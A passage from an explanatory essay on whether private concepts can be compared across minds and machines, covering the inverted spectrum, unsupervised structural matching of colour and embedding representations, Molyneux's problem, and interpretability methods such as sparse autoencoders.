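Ludwig Wittgenstein had raised a related doubt about a single person. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines someone who keeps a diary of a particular sensation, writing "S" on each day that it occurs. The diarist cannot define "S" in words, so he can only concentrate on the sensation and try to remember it. When he writes "S" again weeks later, he has nothing to check his memory against. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to speak of "right" here.

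A controller that cannot tell when unit 4 has drifted towards orange is in a similar position, but the engineer can compare today's weights with yesterday's. There is a fact about whether the label has kept its old use, even though the controller cannot access it.

Wittgenstein could reply that the engineer's record is a public standard, so the label was never private in his sense. He considers a diarist who discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S". The diarist can now use the sensation to predict an instrument's reading, and Wittgenstein says it then seems not to matter whether the diarist has recognised the sensation correctly.

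Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, quotes another of Wittgenstein's examples, in which everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". People can look only in their own box, so the boxes might contain different things, or nothing, without affecting how anyone uses the word. Rapaport replies that he, at least, has a beetle in his. Sloman and Chrisley differ from both. They hold that an engineer could open the boxes and compare the contents, but that only the owner of a box could use their private way of classifying what is in it.

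*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* argues that experience is hard to describe because there is no shared object to refer to. In its thought experiment, a machine in a closed room receives all its information through an array of signal lights. The machine can also recall earlier patterns of lights, along with a signal that marks them as recalled. Two machines can both look at a rectangle, but each machine's recalled patterns come from its own earlier signals, so the machines have no external object by which to match them.

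Describing one sensation in terms of another does not solve this problem, according to the same paper. If two people say that a pain feels like the prick of a needle, this guarantees only that they associate sensations in similar ways. The paper concludes that outsiders can establish whether a system has qualia, but not whether its red is the same as someone else's. Unlike Sloman and Chrisley, it treats the second question as meaningful but unanswerable.

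The missing object may be easier to replace than the paper allows, because a recalled rectangle usually traces back to a real one. Two machines could look at the same rectangle, recall what they saw, and pair the results. They would be matching the recalled patterns by their common cause, as they did with the original signals, without comparing either directly. This method would work much less well for a mood that has no regular cause outside the person.

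### Matching concepts by their place

In their second step, Sloman and Chrisley say that a private concept gets its meaning from its place in a set. If so, we might expect concepts with corresponding places in two sets to have corresponding meanings. Sloman and Chrisley could answer that each concept is related only to the others in *its own* set. But each chapter in a copy of a book is also ordered only relative to the other chapters in that copy, and we can still ask whether the third chapters of two copies match.

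Matching by place works only if the places are different enough to tell apart, and in the *inverted spectrum* they may not be. Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another. In Rapaport's version, two people with normal colour vision look at a traffic light. Both call the top light red, and agree that it is roughly the colour of a fire engine and different from the bottom light. It still seems possible that red looks to one of them as green looks to the other.

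Swapping only red and green would be easy to detect. Someone who saw those two colours swapped but orange unchanged would say that an orange looks more like grass than like a tomato. An inversion can go unnoticed only if it is a *symmetry*, meaning that it preserves every likeness and difference among the colours.

Suppose six hues are spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta. Neighbouring hues are 1 apart, hues two steps apart are 1.73 apart, and opposite hues are 2 apart. A symmetry can move red to any of the six positions. Yellow must stay next to red, so it can go in two positions, and the positions of the other four hues are then fixed. This gives 6 × 2 = 12 symmetries, which are six rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and six reflections. Two learners whose only colours were these six could match their colours in 12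 equally good ways.

Suppose both learners also have pink, halfway between red and the centre of the circle. Pink is 0.5 from red, 0.87 from yellow and magenta, 1.32 from green and blue, and 1.5 from cyan. Red is the only hue with another colour 0.5 away, so it has to stay in place. The only remaining change is a reflection that swaps yellow with magenta and green with blue.

Finally, suppose both learners also have a pale yellow on the line from the centre to yellow, 0.2 from yellow. The reflection would move it to a position near magenta where neither learner has a colour. The only symmetry left is the one that moves nothing, so there is exactly one way to pair the two learners' colours.

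An extra colour does not always rule out every reflection. If the pale yellow had been 0.5 from yellow, as pink is from red, a different reflection could have swapped red with yellow and pink with pale yellow.

| Colours the learners have | Symmetries | Colours that never move |
|---|---|---|
| Six hues | 12 | None |
| Six hues and pink | 2 | Red, cyan, pink |
| Six hues, pink, and a pale yellow 0.5 from yellow | 2 | None |
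| Six hues, pink, and a pale yellow 0.2 from yellow | 1 | All eight |

The second row shows that comparison can work for some concepts and fail for others. The learners could be confident that their reds correspond but unable to tell whether one learner's yellow matches the other's yellow or magenta. For people, the answer depends on how lopsided their measured colour similarities are.

A lopsided structure rules out a rearrangement of the same experiences, but another person's red could still be a quality that never occurs in your experience. Rapaport notes that the argument works without an inversion, as long as two people's qualia differ.

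### Inverting more than the colours

Chalmers imagines a physically identical twin who has a blue experience where Chalmers has a red one, and vice versa. The twin still calls blood "red" because he learned that word for the experience blood gives him.

A simple model shows how far such an inversion has to reach. Let each colour experience be three numbers, for red, green and blue, and let $s$ be the swap that exchanges the first and third. If the original's experience is $x$, the twin's is $s(x)$. Now suppose both of them perform the same mental operation $f$ on what they see, such as imagining it in a different colour. For the twin's experience to remain the exact inversion of the original's, the operation has to satisfy

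$$f(s(x)) = s(f(x))$$

In other words, swapping and then performing the operation must give the same result as performing the operation and then swapping. Mathematicians call such an operation *equivariant*. Imagining a scene in shades of grey meets the condition if it replaces all three numbers with their average, because the swap does not change the average.

Other operations fail. An example is asking both twins to look at some blood, imagine its colour shifted one step (red to green, green to blue, or blue to red), and name the result.

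| Who imagines the change | Experience of blood | Experience after the change | Word used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Red | Green | "Green" |
| Twin, if he makes the same change | Blue | Red | "Blue" |
| Twin, if he makes the reverse change | Blue | Green | "Green" |

In the second row, the twin says "blue" because he experiences red when he looks at the sea. But a physically identical twin has to say the same word as the original, so he must be making the reverse change, as in the third row. The inversion must therefore affect what he does when he imagines colours. It must also affect his memories, or he would notice that blood no longer looked as it used to.

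The three numbers in a colour such as (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) can be ordered in six ways, each giving a different colour. Reordering pure red, (1, 0, 0), gives only three colours, and reordering a medium grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), gives only the same grey. So even in a completely symmetrical colour space, every inversion of this kind leaves grey unchanged, and the twins' greys correspond.

The model also raises a doubt about how we imagine the twin. You can report that red and blue differ because you can picture both at once. But suppose surgeons connected the twins' brains so that each received the other's colour signals. Since the brains are physically identical, the incoming signals would be just like each twin's own, and neither could report a difference. To imagine that one twin has red and the other blue, we have to adopt a point of view that includes both experiences, from which it seems nobody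 could report a difference.

Chalmers claims that an inversion is logically possible, not that anyone could detect it, so this does not refute him. It does weaken the support his claim gets from our ability to picture the two cases side by side.

### Newman's objection

Some comparisons by structure may succeed too easily. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would amount to knowing almost nothing. He argued that any collection with enough things in it has a set of relations that gives it whatever structure you like.

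If we put six coins in any order and call two coins "linked" when they are next to each other, or when one is first and the other last, then "linked" arranges the coins in a ring. It counts as a relation because, in mathematics, a relation is just a list of pairs. Any six things can be arranged in a ring this way, so the claim that *some* relation arranges a learner's six colour concepts in a ring implies only that there are six of them.

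On this standard, all 720 ways of pairing one learner's six concepts with another's six preserve structure, because we can always choose a relation in the second learner that fits the pairing. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed the problem himself, and said he had been assuming some knowledge of relations in space and time between perceptions and the things around them.

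The usual reply is to specify which relation counts. It could be perceptual, such as how often a learner mistakes one colour for another, or causal, such as the similarity of the light that activates two units. Whether a learner's six hues form a ring under that relation is then a matter of fact. If they do, the 720 possible pairings fall to 12, or to fewer if the learner's other colours break the symmetry.

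The relation also has to be the same in both learners. The engineer can make sure of this by counting each machine's mistakes in the same way. If the relation that matters is felt likeness, which only the learner knows, we would have to ask whether one learner's felt likeness is the same as another's. That is the original question, asked about a relation instead of a colour. Comparison by structure therefore needs at least some relations that outsiders can identify.

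The second step of Sloman and Chrisley's argument does not show that comparing concepts across two machines is incoherent, on either reading of a concept's "place". If the place includes only what the controller can use, then "unit 4" has the same place as every other label, because the controller can only tell its labels apart. The labels then have too little meaning to distinguish them. If the place also includes the distances in the classifier, the engineer can compare the labels in two machines by using those distances to match them.

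### Which question has no answer

The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whom Chrisley and Sloman discuss, treats understanding another creature's experience as a kind of translation. You describe your own mind and the other creature's in objective terms, then look for an experience of yours that has the same or a similar function to the creature's. If you have no such experience, you cannot understand what the creature's experience is like unless you can extend your range of experiences.

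Chrisley and Sloman object that this will not satisfy people who think two experiences could have the same function but feel different. To explain what those people mean, they use a stricter sense of translation, in which two thoughts match only if they contain the very same concept. In this sense, nobody can know what it is like to be anyone else. But this result follows from how they identify concepts. If a concept counts as the same only when it belongs to the same learner, two learners cannot share a concept however similar they are.

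Rapaport suggests that a physical state can play the role of red in a mind much as a set can play the role of the number 3. Mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets in more than one way. In one version, 3 is a set with one member, and in another it is a set with three members. Both versions obey the same laws of arithmetic, so no calculation will show which one we are using.

We can therefore ask whether two learners have a state that plays the same role, and investigate this by examining how each state relates to other states and to the world. We can also ask whether the same kind of physical state plays that role in both, which might require scanning their brains or inspecting their circuits. Sloman and Chrisley accept that both questions make sense.

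Their charge of incoherence applies when a learner uses its private label to ask whether another learner has *this*, without specifying a role or a physical state. If the label works only through the learner's own monitors, nothing determines what it would mean for the label to apply to another learner. Like the question about the cup on the train, this question can't be answered until something more is specified.

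Someone who believes in the inverted spectrum will reply that the question is already complete, because "this" refers to a felt quality that another person either has or lacks. That reply is right only if there is more to a quality than its role and its physical basis, which Sloman and Chrisley deny. They can use their argument about concepts to explain why the question seems meaningful, but they cannot show from that argument alone that no such quality exists.

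## Experiments that match representations by their structure alone

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to learn the language of an isolated people without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but first she needs to work out which of the speakers' expressions means "same". If she takes that expression to mean "part of the same animal as" instead, the answers fit "rabbit part" as well as "rabbit". Quine concluded that rival translations could each fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, and that no further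 fact would make one of them correct. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

Quine's linguist sees the same rabbit as the speaker, and an engineer can show two machines the same red lamp. Several research groups have tried to match representations without such shared observations. They use only the similarities and differences among the items within each learner, and look for the pairing that makes the two sets of relations agree. This is less evidence than Quine's linguist has, but it is sometimes enough to pair most items correctly.

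### Three items and six pairings

Suppose one learner represents red, orange and blue. The distance between red and orange is 2, between red and blue 6, and between orange and blue 7. A second learner has three representations that we know only as X, Y and Z. The distance between X and Y is 8, between X and Z 3, and between Y and Z 6. For each way of pairing the colours with X, Y and Z, we can subtract the matching distances, square the differences and add them up.

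| Partners of red, orange and blue | Red–orange | Red–blue | Orange–blue | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z, X, Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| X, Z, Y | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Z, Y, X | 16 | 9 | 1 | 26 |
| Y, Z, X | 16 | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| X, Y, Z | 36 | 9 | 1 | 46 |
| Y, X, Z | 36 | 0 | 16 | 52 |

The best pairing matches Z with red, X with orange and Y with blue. The match for blue is fairly secure, since the two best pairings agree on it. The other two matches depend on orange being slightly further from blue than red is. If both distances had been 6, the two best pairings would have tied at 5, because swapping red and orange would have left the distances between the first learner's colours unchanged.

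*It's a (Blind) Match!*, a study of images and text, writes the general problem in much the same way. With $D$ for the first table of distances, $D'$ for the second and $\pi$ for a pairing, the squared version is

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. Trying every pairing soon becomes impractical, since ten items already have 3,628,800.

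*Gromov–Wasserstein matching* makes the search easier by allowing partial matches. Imagine that each of the first learner's $n$ items holds $1/n$ of a pile of sand. A transport plan $\Gamma$ moves the sand so that each of the second learner's items also ends up with $1/n$, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the amount that goes from item $i$ to item $k$. The best plan is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

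A plan has a high cost if it sends two nearby items to partners that are far apart. In the example, the best pairing moves each third of the sand to a single partner. The formula counts each pair of items in both orders and weights each by 1/3 × 1/3, so the cost is 2 × 2 / 9, or about 0.44.

A computer can improve a plan for matching items through small changes, but it may get stuck on a plan that no small change improves. Researchers therefore start from many random plans and keep the result that best matches the two structures. They use the items' names only afterwards, to count how many items were matched to the right partner.

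### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, applied this method to judgements of colour. They recruited 488 people from the general population and 548 who said they were colour-blind. They excluded those who did not finish, answered carelessly or had online test results that did not fit their claim to be colour-blind. This left 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had some red-green deficiency. Participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked on an eight-step scale.

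The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody judged more than 162 of them. The team therefore pooled 9,600 ratings from 128 people at a time to estimate one table of distances for each group. They compared 20 random pairs of groups for each type of comparison.

Between two groups with typical vision, an average of 51 per cent of colours were matched correctly, compared with 1.1 per cent by chance. For 94 per cent of colours, the correct match was among the five most likely. Results were similar between two colour-blind groups, at 57 and 95 per cent, but between a typical group and a colour-blind one they were only 3.8 and 11.7 per cent. This is probably because reds and greens were close together in the colour-blind table but far apart in the typical one.

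All the participants were native English speakers, and Kawakita and colleagues accept that the ratings may reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look to them. But the colour-blind participants also spoke English and lived among the same objects, such as tomatoes and grass. If language and surroundings were enough to produce matching structures, the colour-blind and colour-typical groups should have matched. This suggests that the structure depends heavily on the viewers' eyes, which share a design among people with typical vision.

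The results concern groups, so they do not show that any two individuals match. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers fitted a separate space of 58 colours to each person's judgements and found that these personal spaces better predicted the person's remaining judgements. Averaging 128 people hides such differences. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

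### A language model that matches people

The same laboratory had already compared people with two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, gave the models the 93 colours as written codes and asked them to rate every pair. The researchers also calculated distances directly from two standard colour coordinate systems, RGB and LAB.

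| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation between the tables | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB coordinates | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB coordinates | 0.60 | 5.4% |

The correlation in the table pairs each colour with itself, such as red with red, and measures how well the ratings then agree. LAB has a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but matches fewer colours. Two sets of ratings can correlate highly because they agree about broad groups, such as reds against blues, even if they differ on the neighbours of each shade. Matching individual colours correctly requires those finer details to agree too.

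GPT-4's score is also higher than the 51 per cent for two groups of people, but this does not mean that GPT-4 matches people better than they match each other. GPT-4 was compared with the average ratings of all the participants with typical vision, which contain less random error than the ratings of 128 participants.

GPT-4 has no eyes, so a shared visual system cannot explain why it matches people. The codes specify how much red, green and blue each colour contains, but RGB distances use the same information and do not produce the same match. The most likely source is the enormous amount of text in which people describe, compare and recommend colours. GPT-4 would then match people because it learned from them, much as the blind participants in earlier studies learned that red is closer to orange than to green.

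This limits what can be inferred about experience from a match. Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, and use the language model as a cautionary example. The philosopher Keith Allen makes the same point about language models in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, where he criticises attempts to infer identical experiences from identical structures. The failure to match typical and colour-blind groups is more informative, because if experiences have to stand in the relations that people report, two groups with such different tables cannot have the same set of colour experiences.

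### One mind with two senses

A single mind may also have to match two sets of representations. In 1688 the Irish politician William Molyneux asked John Locke about a man born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell by looking which was which? Molyneux and Locke thought not, while the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought he could. *Old and new versions of the Molyneux question* (Spence and Di Stefano, 2024) suggests that Leibniz may have believed that seen and felt shapes share an underlying structure.

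The man could not solve the problem by comparing the distance between the two objects, because each sense gives him only one distance, and it fits both ways of pairing the felt objects with the seen ones. He would have to use the structure within each object, such as the corners that he can both feel and see on a cube but not on a sphere.

Richard Held and colleagues tested the question in 2011 with five patients aged 8 to 17, whom doctors in India had treated for congenital blindness. Within two days of surgery, each patient examined a block-like shape and then tried to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98 per cent of the time using only touch and 92 per cent using only sight. When they felt the shape and then had to find it by sight, they scored 58 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The team retested three of them later, in one case after only five days, and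 Spence and Di Stefano put the new scores at around 80 per cent.

Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question was probably no. Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, replied that the patients may not yet have been able to see solid shapes. They could have passed the sight-only test by comparing outlines or overall appearance. In other research, newly sighted people saw a shaded picture of a cube as several separate objects. If the patients' vision worked like this, they had nothing suitable to compare with the shape they had felt. Schwenkler suggested using flat figures, or putting the objects on a rotating platform, since movement seems to help newly sighted people see shapes.

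Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, pointed out that easier shapes could create another problem, because patients might work out the answer by reasoning. A patient might see that one shape has four corners and remember counting four by touch. This would not settle Molyneux's question as Clarke understands it, which asks whether people can recognise the shape without such reasoning. But it would still be matching by structure, since the patient would be using a relation that both senses preserve.

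The later improvement may have a simpler explanation. Between the tests, the patients had spent days or months looking at things while touching them, which gave them as many paired examples as they needed. Held and colleagues asked whether the link could develop from separate experience of sight and touch, but their study could not answer this. *Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a case with the same limitation. On the second day after surgery, a girl recognised by sight an object she had held while looking at it. On the third day she recognised one she had only held, but by then she had often seen what she was touching.

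Experiments on chicks can exclude paired experience of sight and touch. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (2024), Versace, Freeland and Emmerson hatched chicks in darkness and gave them either smooth or bumpy objects to touch for 24 hours. When the chicks first saw light, those that had touched smooth objects approached a smooth one more than the other chicks did. So the chicks had some link between the two senses before they could learn one. But the link may be innate, in which case it evolved and the chicks did not have to find it.

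### Words, pictures and sounds

Researchers can control a computer's experience much more strictly. Language programs commonly represent a word as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places it near words used in similar ways. In 2017 Guillaume Lample, Alexis Conneau and colleagues trained a program to translate between languages using a separate collection of text in each language, without any sentences paired with their translations.

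To match individual words, a program can look for a rotation that lays one language's cloud of points over the other's. Once it has a rough pairing of words $x_i$ and $y_i$, it can calculate the rotation $Q$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - Q y_i\rVert^2$$

It can then pair the words that have ended up closest and repeat the calculation. This works only if the two clouds have similar shapes. The clouds for English and French probably do, because their speakers write about many of the same animals, foods and events.

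Brett Roads and Bradley Love extended the idea to different types of data in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019). They compared concepts derived from text, images and audio, and found a strong signal that could guide matching without labels. The signal was weak with only a few concepts, which makes sense because three concepts give three distances to compare, while a hundred give 4,950. Adding audio to text and images made it stronger. Roads and Love attribute the agreement to the data all coming from the same reality. But people took the pictures and wrote the text, so the data also reflect human interests.

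Objects are harder to match individually than by category. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses Gromov–Wasserstein matching to compare people's judgements of how alike object images are with image-processing networks. Networks that learned without labels or text could capture broad categories, so an animal might be matched to the wrong animal but not to a tool. Matching individual objects precisely depended on linguistic information. This may be because language helps a network make finer distinctions, or because people use words when they judge similarity.

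*It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025) matched images with text and found that pairings with less mismatch tended to be more accurate. It reports that its results also hold for networks with random weights, which makes them harder to explain by learning. Such networks have learned nothing about the world, so any useful structure they have must come from their design and from the inputs themselves. Even an untrained network may give similar inputs similar internal states.

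### Whether large networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the hypothesis holds that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even if they have different designs and learn from different types of data. Huh and colleagues suggest this happens because the networks all approach the same statistical model of the world. The main evidence is that the representations of more capable language models match those of larger vision models more closely.

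Evidence that two models have similar representations normally comes from paired examples. Researchers give a vision model some pictures and a language model their captions, then score how consistently pictures that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model. A high score shows similar structure, but it does not show that anyone could match the pictures to the captions without already knowing the pairs.

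*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) emphasises that the vision and language models learned from separate collections of data. This rules out the simplest explanation for the match, that both models saw the same files, but the match could still come from human selection, since people photograph and write about much the same things.

Models may also form similar representations because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion adjustable weights using CKA, a measure that equals 1 when two patterns of similarity agree perfectly. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made the models less alike. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared design and shared data and is not evidence of a common model of reality.

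The figures show that similar design can produce a high score by itself, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Even if two models are more alike before training than after it, their similarity after training may not come only from their design. To find out what the models learned in common, researchers would have to separate the similarity that training added from the similarity that it removed.

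The measures can also rise for reasons unrelated to learning. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Gröger and colleagues proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger models allow more chance correlations, which could account for part of the apparent convergence. Depth gives a simple illustration. If two models have 10 layers each, researchers can compare 100 pairs of layers and report the best score. If each pair had an independent 1 per cent chance of reaching some high score by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is

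$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Two models with 40 layers each would have 1,600 pairs of layers, so at least one high score by chance would be almost certain. Real layers are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but deeper models would still have an advantage.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that newer language models still follow the trend, provided the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language models can even agree more than models trained to connect images with text, but they agree much less than two vision models or two language models do. Despite the criticism, then, some of the similarity does come from what pictures and text have in common, but much of the similarity between networks of the same type must have a narrower source than the world they both represent.

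### Translating between text encoders

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Rishi Jha and colleagues, introduces vec2vec, a method that translates between text encoders without paired examples. A text encoder is a network that turns a passage into an embedding, and two encoders may give the same passage completely different numbers. Vec2vec receives embeddings from both encoders, but no pairs known to come from the same passage.

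The method learns small converters that take each encoder's embeddings into a common space and out again. Training rewards translations that another network cannot distinguish from the target encoder's real embeddings. It also requires that translating an embedding to the other encoder's space and back returns roughly the original numbers, and that translation preserves the distances between passages. The distance requirement uses the same principle as the three-item example, but the converters can also translate new passages once trained.

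The team tested vec2vec on 65,536 passages in batches of 8,192. For one pair of encoders, the results were as follows.

| Method | Average similarity to the correct embedding (1 is the same direction) | Correct passage ranked first | Average rank of the correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |

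Guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096. Optimal transport, the older family of methods to which Gromov–Wasserstein matching belongs, produced embeddings that pointed in roughly the right direction but almost never identified the passage. As with the colours, a respectable average similarity can hide a complete failure to match individual items. (*mini-vec2vec* (2025) takes up the same task with simpler, linear transformations.)

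Vec2vec is the clearest success here at matching representations without paired examples, but the encoders it matched had much in common. Both had learned from human text, and the team trained and tested vec2vec on passages from the same collection. The result is little evidence of whether such matching would work for learners with different senses or in different surroundings.

### What a pairing says about content

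The experiments reduce doubt about which items correspond, but Quine also doubted that we can determine what those items stand for, and even a good match would not settle that. Suppose a program correctly pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit" using only the relations between words. Someone who thinks "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part" can accept the pairing and add that "rabbit" could be read the same way. Both readings keep every word in the same place relative to the others, so comparing distances cannot show which is right.

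*The Concept of Representation in ML* makes a similar complaint, that convergence between networks lacks a criterion for fixing content. It suggests looking at how a network uses its representations in a task. This would help in some cases, such as when two learners have matching states but one uses them to avoid snakes and the other to sort photographs. Comparing only the distances between states would not reveal that difference.

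One experiment tests whether a model uses the representations being matched. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The directions in language and vision models mostly agree after a single rotation. The researchers then took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. This changed which object the second model reported in that region, but not what it reported elsewhere in the image.

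The rotation came from known pairs of words, so this is not a match by structure alone. But it shows that the paired directions play corresponding roles in producing answers, which a table of distances cannot. That would be enough for an engineer who wanted to know which direction makes the model report a rabbit. Quine would object that any region containing a rabbit also contains undetached rabbit parts, so the result does not settle which of the two the direction represents.

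## Describing what neural networks have learned in human terms

Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, want to describe what a network has learned in terms that people understand. A table that pairs one network's representations with another's is little use to someone who understands neither network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider whether describing a network in human terms is sometimes impossible. They call a machine's concept *alien* if nobody can effectively translate it into human concepts and people are fundamentally unable to comprehend it. They warn that interpretability may be a fundamentally flawed project if a network relies heavily on alien concepts.

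### Unnamed, unfamiliar and alien

People may be able to understand a machine's concept even if human language has no word for it. They already understand some things they have no word for, such as the patch of carpet that wears thin under a desk chair. Other concepts take training. A first-year medical student sees only grey smudges in an X-ray that a radiologist can read, but the student can learn to read it too. A concept is alien only if nobody could grasp it, even with unlimited time, teaching and equipment.

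When researchers fail to explain a concept, it is hard to tell whether the concept is alien, meaning that people can't learn it, or whether the researchers lacked a word for it, a good set of examples or enough time. Success is more informative, because a concept that one person has learned can't be alien.

The definition also treats failing to translate a term and failing to convey its meaning as one problem, though one can occur without the other. Before the six-unit machine added unit 7, it had no unit to match another machine's label for orange-red light, but exposure to the right lamp could still give it one.

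Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability needs something like this conjecture, but they don't argue that it is true, and they leave others to define the class of systems.

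They compare the idea to the way one universal computer can simulate any other. But simulation doesn't require understanding. With enough paper, a person could work through every multiplication in a network and still have no idea what it was calculating. The strong form therefore has to mean that good explanations exist, and the fact that people can follow instructions doesn't establish that.

### Splitting activity into features

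To look for a network's concepts, researchers record its activity at some layer while it processes many inputs. Each recording is a long list of numbers, $x$. Individual numbers rarely correspond to one concept, so researchers often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, with its length fixed at 1, $f_i$ is how active the feature is (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant. In the standard version, training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity small, on average over the recordings:

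$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, which measures what the sum of features misses. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

The penalty can change which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose a network's activity consists of two numbers, one for a lamp's warmth and one for its brightness, and $b$ is zero. A warm, bright lamp gives (1, 1). An autoencoder with one feature for warmth and another for brightness can reconstruct this exactly, with both features' activities at 1. If it also has a "warm and bright" feature, which points halfway between the other two, it can reconstruct (1, 1) with that feature alone, at an activity of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

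| Rule for using features | Warmth and brightness only | With "warm and bright" added |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$, exact reconstruction | Penalty of 0.40 | Penalty of 0.28 |
| At most two active features | Error of 0 | Error of 0 |
| At most one active feature | Error of 1 | Error of 0 |

When warm, bright lamps are common, the penalty favors an autoencoder that creates a combined feature for them. A limit of two features at a time doesn't favor the combined feature, while a limit of one strongly favors it. The network is the same in every case, but whether someone counts two or three "concepts" in it depends on a setting that a researcher chose.

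Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point about sparse autoencoders in general. Using one means assuming that features are directions and that few are active at once. TopK designs keep only a fixed number of the most active features, which further assumes that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. Such assumptions may be good, and they are unavoidable for the same reason that a learner could not recover warmth and brightness from unlabelled readings alone. But finding a feature in one autoencoder is not enough evidence to treat it as a concept that the network has.

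### Scoring a description

The autoencoder identifies each feature only by a number. To describe a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model writes down what they have in common. Someone who sees only this description then predicts the feature's activity on new passages, and the researchers compare the predictions with its actual activity.

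Here is an invented feature with three candidate descriptions. A tick means that the description predicts activity.

| Passage | Real activity | "Sport" | "Tennis" | "Racket sports" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tennis final | 9 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| A tennis lesson | 8 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| A squash match | 6 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| A football match | 1 | ✓ | | |
| A recipe | 0 | | | |
| A storm | 0 | | | |
| Correlation with real activity | | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

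"Racket sports" gets the best score only because one passage is about a squash match. Without that passage, "tennis" would make the same predictions and score equally well. The participant learning the word "flurg" had the same problem, since several meanings fitted the examples she had seen. More passages help, though they never cover every case. "Tennis" also scores well despite being wrong about squash, so a description can score well without being nearly right.

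A score of this kind also doesn't measure what the feature does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three requirements from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activity to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and changing the pattern must be able to make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. A description's score bears only on the first requirement. To test the other two, researchers have to intervene, for example by inserting the racket-sports feature while the network reads the recipe and checking whether it then writes about serves and volleys.

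### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so it is unsurprising if people can describe some of their features. DeepMind's program AlphaZero is a harder case because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have.

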